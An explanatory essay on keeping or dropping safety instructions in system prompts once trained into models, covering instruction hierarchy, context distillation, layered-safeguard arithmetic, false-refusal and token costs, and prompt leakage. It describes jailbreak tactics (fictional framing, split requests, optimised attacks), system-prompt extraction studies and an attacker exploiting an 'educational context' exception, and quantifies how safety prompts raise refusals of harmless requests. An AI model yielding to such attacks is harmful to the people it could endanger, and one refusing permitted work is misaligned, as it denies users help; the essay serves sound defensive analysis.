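# Keeping safety instructions in deployed prompts after training them into the model

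## System prompts and trained safety policies

Companies that sell AI language models write safety policies, which are rules on what a model should refuse, limit or handle with care. A company can apply a policy by sending its text to the model with every conversation, or by training the model to follow the rules without seeing them. Companies often do both, and then have to decide whether to keep sending the text.

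### What the model reads

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. In *Context windows*, a page for software developers, Anthropic compares the window to working memory. It holds everything the model can refer to while composing a reply, including the reply itself. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has a window of one million tokens. Anthropic estimates in *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

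What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The weights carry over from one conversation to the next, but the context window starts empty each time, so the provider has to put in anything it wants there again. Within a conversation, every turn sends the whole window back through the model, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, so an instruction at the top of a forty-turn chat goes through the model forty times.

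The system prompt is the text that a provider or developer places at the start of the context window, before the user's first message. Users of an app don't normally see it. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reprints parts of the one Anthropic published for its Claude Fable 5.1 apps. One paragraph rules out guidance on making or distributing illegal drugs, while allowing information that could save a life, such as the signs of an overdose. Another tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which users had found grating. Breaking the safety rule could hurt someone, while breaking the style rule would only annoy people, so evidence that a company can safely delete one of them is poor evidence about the other.

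### Whose instructions win

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, divides a model's input into messages by author. System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from whoever built the application, usually a firm whose software sends requests to the model through OpenAI's API. User messages come from the person typing. Tool messages contain text returned by a program, such as web search results. People commonly call system and developer messages together the "system prompt". The developer may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain, or that they exist.

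These authors can disagree, and the instruction hierarchy is the trained rule for what happens then. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and the order is now system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write it as a procedure. Begin with the set of all possible responses, B₀. Go down the roles in order, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy role i. Then

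Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

A lower-ranked instruction applies whenever some response can satisfy it along with every higher-ranked instruction, and otherwise the model ignores it. For example, if the system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234, the model follows a user's request to reply in French, because it can do so without revealing the PIN, but refuses a request for the PIN.

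No code in the product enforces this ranking. The model learned it in training and does not always follow it. Even after Guo and colleagues trained a model against an automated attacker, it failed about 6% of the time on average across 16 tests.

The *Model Spec* has two more levels. The "root" level, above "system", consists mostly of prohibitions, such as those on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Root rules come only from the *Model Spec* and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. The "guideline" level, below "user", contains defaults that context alone can set aside, including most matters of style. For example, if a user wants to talk to a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing stops applying even if nobody says so. Copying a root rule into a system message can't raise the rule's rank, because system messages rank below root, so any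 benefit from the copy must come from something else.

### How a written policy gets into the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights so that some outputs become more likely and others less. For a long time, companies used their written policies only indirectly. People or models consulted the policy to label answers as good or bad, and the model in training had to work out the rule from the labeled examples. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), this takes a lot of data and puts the boundaries in the wrong places.

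Context distillation is a more direct route. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced it, using a 4,600-word prompt made of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt improved the model's behaviour, but it took up room in the window and wasted computation each time. The remedy goes like this. Put the text in front of a request and have the model answer. Delete the text. Then train the model to give the same answer to the request alone. For a safety policy, the aim is

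p(answer | request) ≈ p(answer | policy, request),

where the left side is the model in training and the right side is the model as it was at the start, with the policy in its prompt. The vertical bar means "given". Training shrinks the gap between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities over the answers that the prompted model would give. Say the prompted model refuses a certain request 95% of the time and the bare model 60%. The divergence is then 0.95 ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.40), or about 0.33. Once training has brought the bare model up to 90%, it is about 0.02. It reaches zero only when the two behave identically.

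Training a model on the policy document itself, instead of on answers, teaches it to produce that sort of text, which isn't the same as acting on the policy. *A General Language Assistant* illustrates the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its prompt, a model is nearly certain that 64 comes next, but training on the list doesn't make it expect 64 when the list is absent. Similarly, a model trained on the text of a drug policy might mainly get better at writing drug policies.

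*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) uses the same model as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the prompt. The student, trained on the teacher's answers, needed about one-eleventh as many tokens when used, but it recovered only part of the teacher's advantage. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student writes the practice answers without the prompt, and a teacher that has the prompt scores them token by token, so the student is corrected on mistakes it actually makes. One of the prompts distilled this way was a safety prompt, but its purpose was to help a model classify harmful text, not to make it refuse anything.

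Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 for its reasoning models, builds on the same trick:

1. OpenAI trains a model to be helpful, on data that has nothing to do with safety.
2. It takes a set of safety-related requests, puts the relevant policy text in the system prompt for each, and collects the model's answers along with its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it replies. The working cites the policy. A grader model that can see the policy weeds out the poor examples.
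3. It deletes the system prompts and trains the model on what remains, meaning the request, the working and the answer. This is supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce examples.
4. It moves to reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training favours the ones that score well. The grader again has the policy in view.

Snell and colleagues discarded the model's reasoning and trained only on the final answer. OpenAI also trains on the reasoning, which includes the policy's content. The model therefore learns the rules as well as the behaviour, and can recall them when they aren't in the prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic site so that the police can't find them. The o1 model decodes the message, goes over the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, and declines.

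### Why the deletion matters

Deleting the policy from the prompt before training is the main step that teaches the model to answer well without it. If a company trains with the policy still in the prompt, it raises p(good answer | policy, request) but doesn't directly train p(good answer | request), which may or may not rise as well.

The one clean measurement of this comes from mathematics. In *P2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolved prompts to help a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with problems it kept failing. They then trained the model on the resulting attempts with the prompts removed, and in a comparison run they left the prompts in. On six mathematics benchmarks, with no helper prompts at test time, the model averaged 65.2% when trained with the prompts removed and 55.6% when trained with them left in. Ordinary reinforcement learning without helper prompts gave 60.5%, so leaving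 the prompts in during training was worse than never using them. Lu and colleagues call this a "dependency" effect. Algebra hints differ from rules about refusing, and this is one small model on one training set, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about safety policies. Its direction is what the formula would lead us to expect.

The same dependency can also be useful. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a study of prompts that differ between data generation and training, reports that in earlier work on data with an undesirable property, the property did not emerge later under normal prompts when the training prompts had explicitly asked for it. Presumably the model had learned to associate the property with the request.

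If a provider trains a model with the production prompt (the prompt the finished product uses) in place, the product's good behaviour is no evidence that the prompt has become redundant. The provider would have to remove the prompt and test again. A model trained with the prompt deleted shouldn't need it, at least on requests like the ones it was trained on. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines success as the model "behaving as if" the context were there.

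OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's deployed models don't fully follow its written rules. Training can lag behind a change in the rules, or accidentally teach something that contradicts them. It also can't cover every case. A model may give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI adds that deliberative alignment helps with this but isn't a complete solution.

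### Keep, drop, or supply sometimes

A provider can keep a safety policy in the production prompt after training it into the model. This is the cautious default, and in some areas it has lasted. Willison notes that Claude's system prompts have always had sections on illegal substances.

A developer can also drop the safety instructions from the prompt and rely on the weights, plus any filters that run outside the model. Ye and colleagues propose distillation for this purpose because a long prompt adds computation and delay to every request. Training does make some instructions unnecessary. OpenAI used to advise its models to show their work on hard calculations before stating an answer, and now finds that they learn this through reinforcement learning. But that instruction is about method, and ignoring it leads to a wrong answer, which is usually less serious than a safety failure.

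The remaining option is to supply the text only in some conversations. The *Model Spec* allows this, since its system level exists partly so that rules can vary with the product and the user's age. Anthropic already varies its prompts. In *System prompts*, it states that it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, for use in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats get unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned, its answer described further blocks of instructions that are added depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic states.

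### How far a prompt reaches

The provider often doesn't control the prompt, although everything so far assumes it does. Anthropic states that updates to its app prompts do not apply to the Claude API. A firm that builds a homework helper on Claude gets the same weights as the Claude app but not the app's system prompt, so it has to write its own.

This matters most when the system prompt makes up for weaknesses in the trained model. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that the models had got worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and saw room for improvement on child safety. It reported that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed these problems, but the homework helper would not get those updates.

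OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages into API requests, above anything the developer writes, so its prompts can apply more widely than Anthropic's app prompts.

A company that releases its model's weights can recommend a system prompt, but users can delete it. Ye and colleagues ran Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models under medical and safety prompts from other researchers, and neither company had any say in it. The downloaded models kept the training Meta and Alibaba had given them, although anyone who has the weights can train them further.

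## When a second copy of a policy adds protection

Where the provider does control the prompt, the usual argument for leaving a trained-in policy there is defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends this for general-purpose AI, with layers that are independent as well as overlapping. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection depends on independence. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide. In the second case, nine of the safeguards add no protection.

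### Two safeguards in one model

For a policy that is in both the weights and the prompt,

P(harm) = P(training fails) × P(prompt fails | training fails).

Training fails on a harmful request if the model complies with it when the prompt contains no policy text. The second factor is the share of those requests that the model still complies with after the provider adds the text.

Suppose training fails on 2% of harmful requests, and the prompt instructions alone, given to a model not trained on the policy, fail on 10%. These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative. If the two kinds of failure are independent, both occur on 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of harmful requests, a tenth of the failure rate without the instructions. But if the instructions also fail in 80% of the cases where training fails, the rate is 0.02 × 0.80 = 1.6%, so the instructions prevent only a fifth of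 the failures.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around small open models. They write the joint failure rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. The 1.6% case needs a ρ of only one third, which looks mild. With failure rates of 2% and 10%, though, ρ can't exceed three sevenths, and at that point the prompt fails every time training does.

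Overlap on this scale is plausible because the same weights that hold the policy also determine whether the model follows the prompt. A user might present a request for drug synthesis as fiction, or split it into questions that each look innocent. If the model doesn't recognise the request, it won't apply a rule about drug synthesis, whether the rule is in the prompt or the weights. The model also learns in training to put system instructions above the user's, so an attack that disrupts this ranking gets past both copies.

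Other failures come from gaps in training, where the examples missed a kind of request or a recent rule change. A model with such a gap will probably follow the rule once it is in the prompt. The 80% is then an average over disguised requests and gaps. If the prompt text never helps against a disguise and fails 10% of the time on a gap, an average of 80% means that disguises account for seven in nine of the training failures. The value of the second copy depends mostly on the mix of disguises and gaps, which will differ between policies.

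Alotaibi and Ahmed's data fit this picture. Their main model was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training, and one of their safeguards was a system prompt that primed it to refuse. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, the prompt cut the number that succeeded from 7 to 3. They also ran 800 attack prompts, written by an automated search that kept whatever worked. Of these, 588 succeeded without the safety prompt and about 570 succeeded with it. Their reported correlation of 0.645 between the two outcomes implies that about 522 succeeded both times. So the safety prompt failed on 89% of the attacks that training had failed on. That figure is probably too high for a current model and ordinary users, because a weak model under optimized attack is close to a worst case.

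In the same data, about 48 attacks worked only when the safety prompt was there. Some of those results are grading noise, and the search had tuned an eighth of the attacks against this prompt. Still, the formula leaves out such cases because it assumes that adding a safeguard never spoils a refusal the model would have made without it. That's true of a filter that can only block answers, but a prompt changes the input to every answer.

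### A separate checker

Many products also run a second model that reads the request or the reply and can block it. There is no particular reason for an attacker's wording that works on the first model to work on the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed's checker, a separate model trained to classify text against a safety policy, blocked 786 of the 800 attacks.

Separate models can still miss the same dangerous actions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens with different checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a production database. Two Claude models each missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions. They had 29 misses in common, compared with about 6 if their failures had been independent. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 75 and had 7 misses in common with one of those models, compared with about 8 expected under independence.

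If Yang's first result is applied to the example, a checker that also misses half of what training misses brings the 2% down to 1%, compared with 1.6% for the prompt and 0.2% for a fully independent safeguard. The fixed rules come closest to independence, but they missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for, so an independent safeguard still needs some competence to be useful. A checker doesn't strictly need different weights, because judging a finished reply is a different job from answering the request. Guo and colleagues used a second run of the same model to judge its replies, and they report that human attackers' success fell from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks.

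### What the extra refusals cost

So far the prompt looks weak though still worth having, since 1.6% is less than 2%. But the model also reads it on harmless requests, which are far more common.

If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, lowering the failure rate from 2% to 1.6% reduces failures from 20 to 16, so the prompt prevents 4. If the prompt also raises the rate of false refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request, by half a percentage point, it adds about 5,000 false refusals across the 999,000 harmless requests, or about 1,250 for each failure prevented.

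Half a point may look like an arbitrary choice, but it follows from the best evidence on what safety prompts do. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under many different system prompts. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones (d′) from how reluctant it is to refuse at all (c):

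d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The measures c and d′ are both calculated from the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds, and a higher d′ means the model is better at telling the two kinds apart. All 13 models had a lower c under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Spelling out the rules and adding a default for unclear cases lowered average c from 0.51 to 0.36. Average d′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The result rests mainly on ten open models, because the three from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were each tested on only about 30 requests.

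Suppose a prompt changes c but not d′. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 4.1. To refuse 98.4% of harmful requests at the same d′, it has to refuse about 2.5% of harmless ones, an increase of about half a percentage point.

Test scores can make this tradeoff look better than it is. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised one model's refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on unsafe requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% on safe ones. The test had 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, so the prompt added 39 correct refusals and 27 false ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the same rates would add 195 correct refusals and about 108,000 false ones per million requests. Real users would see far fewer false refusals than that, because the test's safe requests deliberately resemble dangerous ones, but the test clearly understates how many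 false refusals the prompt adds for each correct one.

Severity can still justify the trade. With b as the share of requests that are harmful, the prompt pays for itself if one harmful answer is worse than one false refusal by more than

((1 − b) / b) × (rise in false refusals / fall in harmful answers),

which here is 999 × 0.005 / 0.004, or about 1,250. A harmful answer that helps someone culture a pathogen passes easily. A crude joke doesn't. False refusals aren't always cheap either, as when someone asks for the signs of an overdose. And b varies by product. On a service where one request in ten is harmful, the threshold falls to about 11, so the same sentence could be right for one product and wrong for another. The count also leaves out [what the extra text costs in tokens and disclosure], which the provider pays on every request.

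### Other reasons to keep the text

Some arguments for keeping a policy in the prompt don't rely on redundancy. One is speed, since a provider can edit a prompt in hours and retraining takes much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. OpenAI therefore added a line to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. A safety fault discovered after launch would need the same remedy. But speed no longer justifies keeping the line once a later model behaves well without it. Prompt edits can also introduce faults quickly. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes an unauthorized change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok,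 after which Grok made false claims of a "white genocide". In April 2026, Anthropic said that a prompt change meant to make Claude less wordy was one cause of a quality problem.

A prompt can also carry facts and laws newer than the training data. One of Anthropic's published prompts states that certain requests to Claude Fable 5 now go to Claude Opus 5, and that users may be confused because the change is "very recent". If a country bans a substance after training ends, the model can learn of the ban only from its context window. This is a good reason to put the name of the substance and the date of the ban in the prompt, but not to repeat the rest of the drug policy, which the model already has and can apply to the new substance. Someone also has to remove the line if the law changes back.

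The case for a true second copy is stronger for rules that training got nearly right, because the failures come from gaps in training and not from disguised requests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models, and that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved the results. The strongest objection draws on Gupta and Tanwisuth's result. A stricter prompt is the right correction if the model is too lenient on a topic, but if the model confuses harmful and harmless requests on that topic, the prompt mostly trades harmful answers for needless refusals. A provider can find out which problem it has by testing the prompt on harmless requests about the same topic.

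The last argument is that a published prompt lets the public read the rules. Neumann and colleagues grant that prompts can document what a developer intends, when it changed its instructions and how it handled an incident. They object that none of this establishes how the model behaves, and that a regulator who relied on prompt text might certify good intentions. A company can also publish its policy without putting it in the prompt, as OpenAI does with the *Model Spec*. The prompt's advantage over a separate document is that it's the text in use, though for Claude that holds only in chats that get the published version.

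### Harm from the text itself

A rule in the prompt may have effects that its author didn't want, partly because it may be too blunt. Training on thousands of examples can teach a policy along with its exceptions, but a one-line version drops most of them. A model told never to discuss drug doses might turn away a parent asking how much paracetamol to give a child. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic concludes that it had been overconstraining its coding tool. Single requests in its own staff's transcripts contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". A rule can include its exceptions, as the drug paragraph in the Fable 5.1 prompt does for life-saving information. That may well work, but more detail isn't enough by itself, since the more explicit prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment produced more refusals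 and no clear gain in telling requests apart.

A rule also has to name what it forbids, so a prompt that lists chemicals the model must not discuss shows the model those names on every request. Still, the Codex line contains the word "goblins", and OpenAI uses it to keep the model from mentioning them. OpenAI also gives users a command that brings goblins back by deleting every instruction that mentions them. But this example concerns one quirk of style, so it is a poor guide to rules about weapons or self-harm. For serious risks, the prompt can name the category and leave the details to training.

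The objection with the widest consequences is that a prompt can hide gaps in training. A company that tests only with its production prompt won't see the faults its API customers encounter without that prompt. Testing both ways and publishing both results would reveal them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares claude.ai with the API without a system prompt, and reports that the safety instructions strengthened the handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. This kind of comparison shows how much the prompt helps and how much the training left undone. It doesn't force a company to fix the training, and a company whose own app already behaves well has less reason to hurry. Holding the model without a prompt to the same release standard as the app would restore the pressure to fix it.

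## What the extra text costs in tokens and disclosure

Providers that remove a policy from the prompt after training it into the model usually say they want either to avoid the cost of processing the text on every request or to keep users from reading the company's rules by getting the model to repeat the text. Both problems are smaller than they seem for a short safety block. Removing the text reliably saves the processing cost, but users may still be able to learn the rules from the trained model.

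### The price of a cached block

Providers charge by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* counts a token as roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 2,000-token safety block is about 1,500 words long. The drug paragraph in the Fable 5.1 prompt is about 75 words long, so a block of that size would hold about twenty such paragraphs.

Before a model writes anything, it has to work through its whole input and turn it into an internal state. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, calls this step the expensive part of handling input. Prompt caching saves the state. When a later request begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads the saved state instead of computing it again, and charges a fraction of the usual price. For a cached block,

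cost per turn = tokens × input price × cache multiplier,

where the multiplier is the fraction of the price that the customer still pays. A 90% discount is a multiplier of 0.1.

Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and has that 90% discount, so the 2,000-token block costs 2,000 × $0.000005 × 0.1 = $0.001 per turn. A service that handles 100 million turns a day, an illustrative figure for a very large app, would pay $100,000 a day for the block.

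Newer models are cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, a multiplier of 0.025. The table applies these prices, and those in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, to the same block and the same 100 million turns.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Cached price per million tokens | Block per day, cached | Block per day, uncached |
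|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $40,000 | $800,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40,000 | $1,600,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $80,000 | $1,600,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $20,000 | $400,000 |

At the cheap end, OpenAI has charged one cent per million cached tokens for its small model GPT-6 Luna, a price at which the block would cost $2,000 a day. The cached price has also been falling faster than the ordinary input price. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $1 per million cached tokens. Two releases later, the input price is down by a fifth and the cached price by four fifths.

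Outside customers pay these prices, and a provider's own cost is lower. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, including training new models, in the June 2026 quarter. At that ratio, $40,000 of usage costs the company about $19,000, and less if training is excluded. The ratio is an average over everything Anthropic sells, so cached text may be more or less profitable. Even at the full list price, a year of the block comes to $14.6 million, less than 0.1% of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026.

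In the earlier example of a million requests, the safety text prevented 4 harmful answers and added about 5,000 false refusals. Including the block in a million turns cost $400 on Fable 5.2, or $100 for each harmful answer prevented. That is also eight cents for each false refusal, so the tokens cost more than the false refusals only if each refusal does less than eight cents' worth of damage to the user and the provider combined.

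The extra output that safety text prompts can easily cost more than the text itself. Fable 5.2 charges $40 per million output tokens, so the $0.0004 it costs to read the 1,500-word block buys only ten tokens of output, or seven or eight words. If the block leads the model to add one sentence of caveats to its reply, or one sentence about the policy to its reasoning, that sentence costs more than reading the block. Martin found a related effect on a customer-support test, using six prompts that each contained one outdated setting or instruction, such as an order to verify everything twice. Cleaning up the prompts lowered the cost on Claude Opus 5.5 by about 9%, which Martin attributes to fewer tool calls and less duplicated reasoning, not to shorter prompts. None of the six planted faults was a safety rule, though a rule that tells the model to check every request against a policy could have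 a similar effect.

By this arithmetic, a safety rule and a style fix of equal length cost the same. At 100 million turns a day, a 30-token line telling Fable 5.2 to avoid an annoying word costs $600 a day. A provider could keep a few dozen such lines without noticing the expense, so the main reason to delete old style fixes has to be their effect on the replies.

### When the cache misses

The low figures depend on the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the price to store it for an hour. If a share h of turns finds the text already stored, and the rest have to store it again for five minutes, the average multiplier on Fable 5.2 is

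0.025h + 1.25(1 − h).

With h at 95%, this comes to about 0.086, so one miss in twenty raises the block's cost from $40,000 to $138,000 a day. A large app shouldn't see many misses on a prompt that all its users share, because at 100 million turns a day, more than a thousand a second, the stored copy hardly has time to expire.

If the homework helper from earlier gets one request every ten minutes, a five-minute cache always expires before the next one. Its developer then pays the full $0.016 per turn for the block, forty times what the large app pays per turn, but at 144 turns a day the total is $2.30.

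Cache misses also occur when the text changes. The prompt must match the cached text byte for byte from the first character, and the model has to reprocess everything after the first difference. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding tool, gives the example of a four-turn conversation. On the second and third turns, the model processes only the newest exchange. The system prompt changes before the fourth turn, so the model has to process the entire request again.

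Text that changes, such as the date, goes last so that conversations can share a cached copy of everything above it. If a 10,000-token prompt opened with the current time, two users who started chatting a minute apart couldn't share a cached copy, because their prompts would differ in the first line. Storing the prompt again for each new conversation would cost $0.10 on Fable 5.2, against $0.002 for reading it from the cache. Willison notes that the Fable 5.1 prompt mentions the date and time once, a few lines from the end, and that this makes sense for caching. For the same reason, a fixed safety block goes near the top with the tool descriptions, and anything that depends on the user, such as a rule for teenagers, goes below it.

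Instructions that change mid-conversation can go in a new message after the existing ones. Martin recommends this over editing the system prompt because it leaves the cached text intact. If a provider does edit the prompt, for instance to add a hotfix, each conversation in progress must be reprocessed once, after which the new version is cached.

### Room in the window

Caching makes the text cheaper but doesn't reduce the space it takes up in the context window. In 2025 the system prompt for the Claude 4 apps, including its tool instructions, ran to about 23,000 tokens, over 11% of a 200,000-token window. The same prompt would fill 2.3% of Fable 5.2's window of about 1 million tokens. A 2,000-token safety block takes up 1% of the smaller window and 0.2% of the larger one.

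Safety text is usually not the largest item in the prompt. The tool definitions that let Claude operate a computer take about 4,500 tokens, and those for a web browser take about 6,600. Removing the safety block would free less than half the space that either set uses. A long prompt also doesn't raise the price per token on Anthropic's recent models, which have the same rate throughout the context window. Crowding may still make a model follow its instructions less well.

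Saving tokens is a much stronger reason to leave long documents out of the prompt than short ones. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that describes the values and priorities the company wants it to have, and the published version is over 35,000 tokens long. Including it in the prompt would cost $0.007 per turn on Fable 5.2, or $700,000 a day at 100 million turns, and would fill more than a sixth of a 200,000-token window. It makes sense to train a document of that size into the model instead. A few paragraphs on drugs or self-harm cost a small fraction as much, so it doesn't follow that a provider should delete them from the prompt too.

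### How often prompts leak

Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its system prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*Just Ask*, 2026) tried it on 41 commercial models in January 2026 and counted all 41 as successes, most on the first attempt.

The 100% figure overstates how much was disclosed. For most of the models, the researchers could not see the real prompt, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar text. Only 2% of the results were word for word, 29% were detailed paraphrases with specific rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general principles about being helpful and avoiding harm.

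A model with no system prompt could produce results like those in the last group by describing how it has learned to behave. Zheng and colleagues reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to providers' APIs, where Anthropic's app prompts don't apply. Some of what they recovered may therefore never have been in a prompt.

The tests with known text give firmer evidence. The researchers wrote a prompt, gave it to four leading models, and measured how closely the extracted version matched it in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.72. An added instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this to 0.68, and a long description of the attacks to watch for lowered it to 0.59. On Claude Opus 4.5, the short instruction made no useful difference, with a score of 0.60 without it and 0.62 with it. A loose paraphrase can also score fairly high, so an average of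 0.72 does not mean that the attacker got 72% of the words.

The researchers also extracted prompts from real products. Claude Code disclosed its prompt of nearly 7,000 tokens when they asked for it. The text extracted from Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool whose prompt is public in its source code, scored 0.87. Providers have since replaced most of these models, and the new ones may resist extraction better. Still, a company writing a prompt today should assume that a determined user can get the gist of it, and sometimes the wording.

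### What leaked safety text is worth

Zheng and colleagues argue that an extracted prompt helps an attacker prepare, because it reveals when the model refuses, which rules take priority and where the exceptions are. In their example, an attacker learns that a model will give detailed answers once a conversation has an "educational context", and then makes a harmful request look educational.

The exceptions in a safety instruction are probably the valuable part to an attacker. Anyone can guess that a chatbot has a rule against helping people make drugs, but the exceptions are harder to guess. How much they help an attacker depends on how the rule is written. An attacker who reads the life-saving exception in the Fable 5.1 drug paragraph might pretend to be worried about an overdose, but the paragraph also rules out specific protocols for dosing, timing and combining drugs. The attacker would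 get overdose signs and warnings about dangerous interactions, which Anthropic is happy to give to anyone.

The experiments in *Just Ask* measure how much of the text attackers can extract, not whether having it makes their attacks more successful. The harm from a leak is therefore inferred, and there is good reason to think it is modest. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a guide from a software security non-profit, points out that attackers can work out many of a system's restrictions by using it and watching the results. If so, a leak only saves attackers the short time they would need to probe the model.

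Obtaining the text doesn't undo the model's training or disable a separate checker, so an attacker still has to find a request that the model will accept and get past any such checker. The text contains no passwords or access keys unless a developer has put them there, which OWASP advises against. One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. The danger comes from relying on the model to enforce the limit, because knowing it is of little use to a thief if the bank's own software enforces it.

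OWASP concludes that a system prompt should not be treated as a secret or a security control. Secrecy is therefore not a reason to delete safety instructions from the prompt, but OWASP's conclusion also counts against relying on them. OWASP recommends independent checks outside the model for anything critical, and it doesn't regard training as a guarantee either.

Anthropic's practice fits the advice on secrecy. It publishes the current and earlier core prompts of its Claude apps, though not the prompt for Claude Code, and Willison keeps a public archive where readers can compare the published versions line by line. An attacker who extracts a published safety paragraph learns nothing new.

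Disclosure matters more for rules that work only while they are secret. If a shop's assistant refers customers who use certain phrases to the fraud team, the rule stops working once the list of phrases leaks. Most safety policies don't depend on secrecy. A policy against helping with weapons should work just as well when the person asking has read it.

### A document that leaked from the weights

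The disclosure argument holds only if a policy is harder for users to extract once it has moved from the prompt into the weights. An episode in late 2025 gives reason to doubt this.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November of that year. When a user named Richard Weiss tried to extract its system prompt, the model several times included a section called "soul_overview". Models often invent parts of their prompts when asked for them, and Weiss at first suspected that had happened here. But when he regenerated the reply ten times, the text was the same each time except for one dropped parenthesis. He eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens, not part of the system prompt, that described Claude's values and how Anthropic wanted it to behave.

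Willison reports in *32 posts tagged “ai-personality”* that in early December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful". On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. At over 35,000 tokens, it is more than ten times as long as the published Opus 4.5 prompt. Anthropic was still revising the document when Weiss found it, so the gap between 14,000 and 35,000 tokens doesn't measure how much he missed.

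So a policy can leak even when it has never been in a production prompt. It is also hard for an outsider to tell whether leaked text came from the prompt or from training, as this episode shows. Zheng and colleagues tested 41 models about a month later, including Opus 4.5. They measured success by agreement between attempts, a test that Weiss's document would have passed easily.

A leak from the weights is in one respect worse than a leak from the prompt, because it is harder to fix. A company can delete a line from its prompt the same day, but text that a model has memorised stays there until the company retrains or replaces the model. The memorised text is also present wherever the model is used, including through the API.

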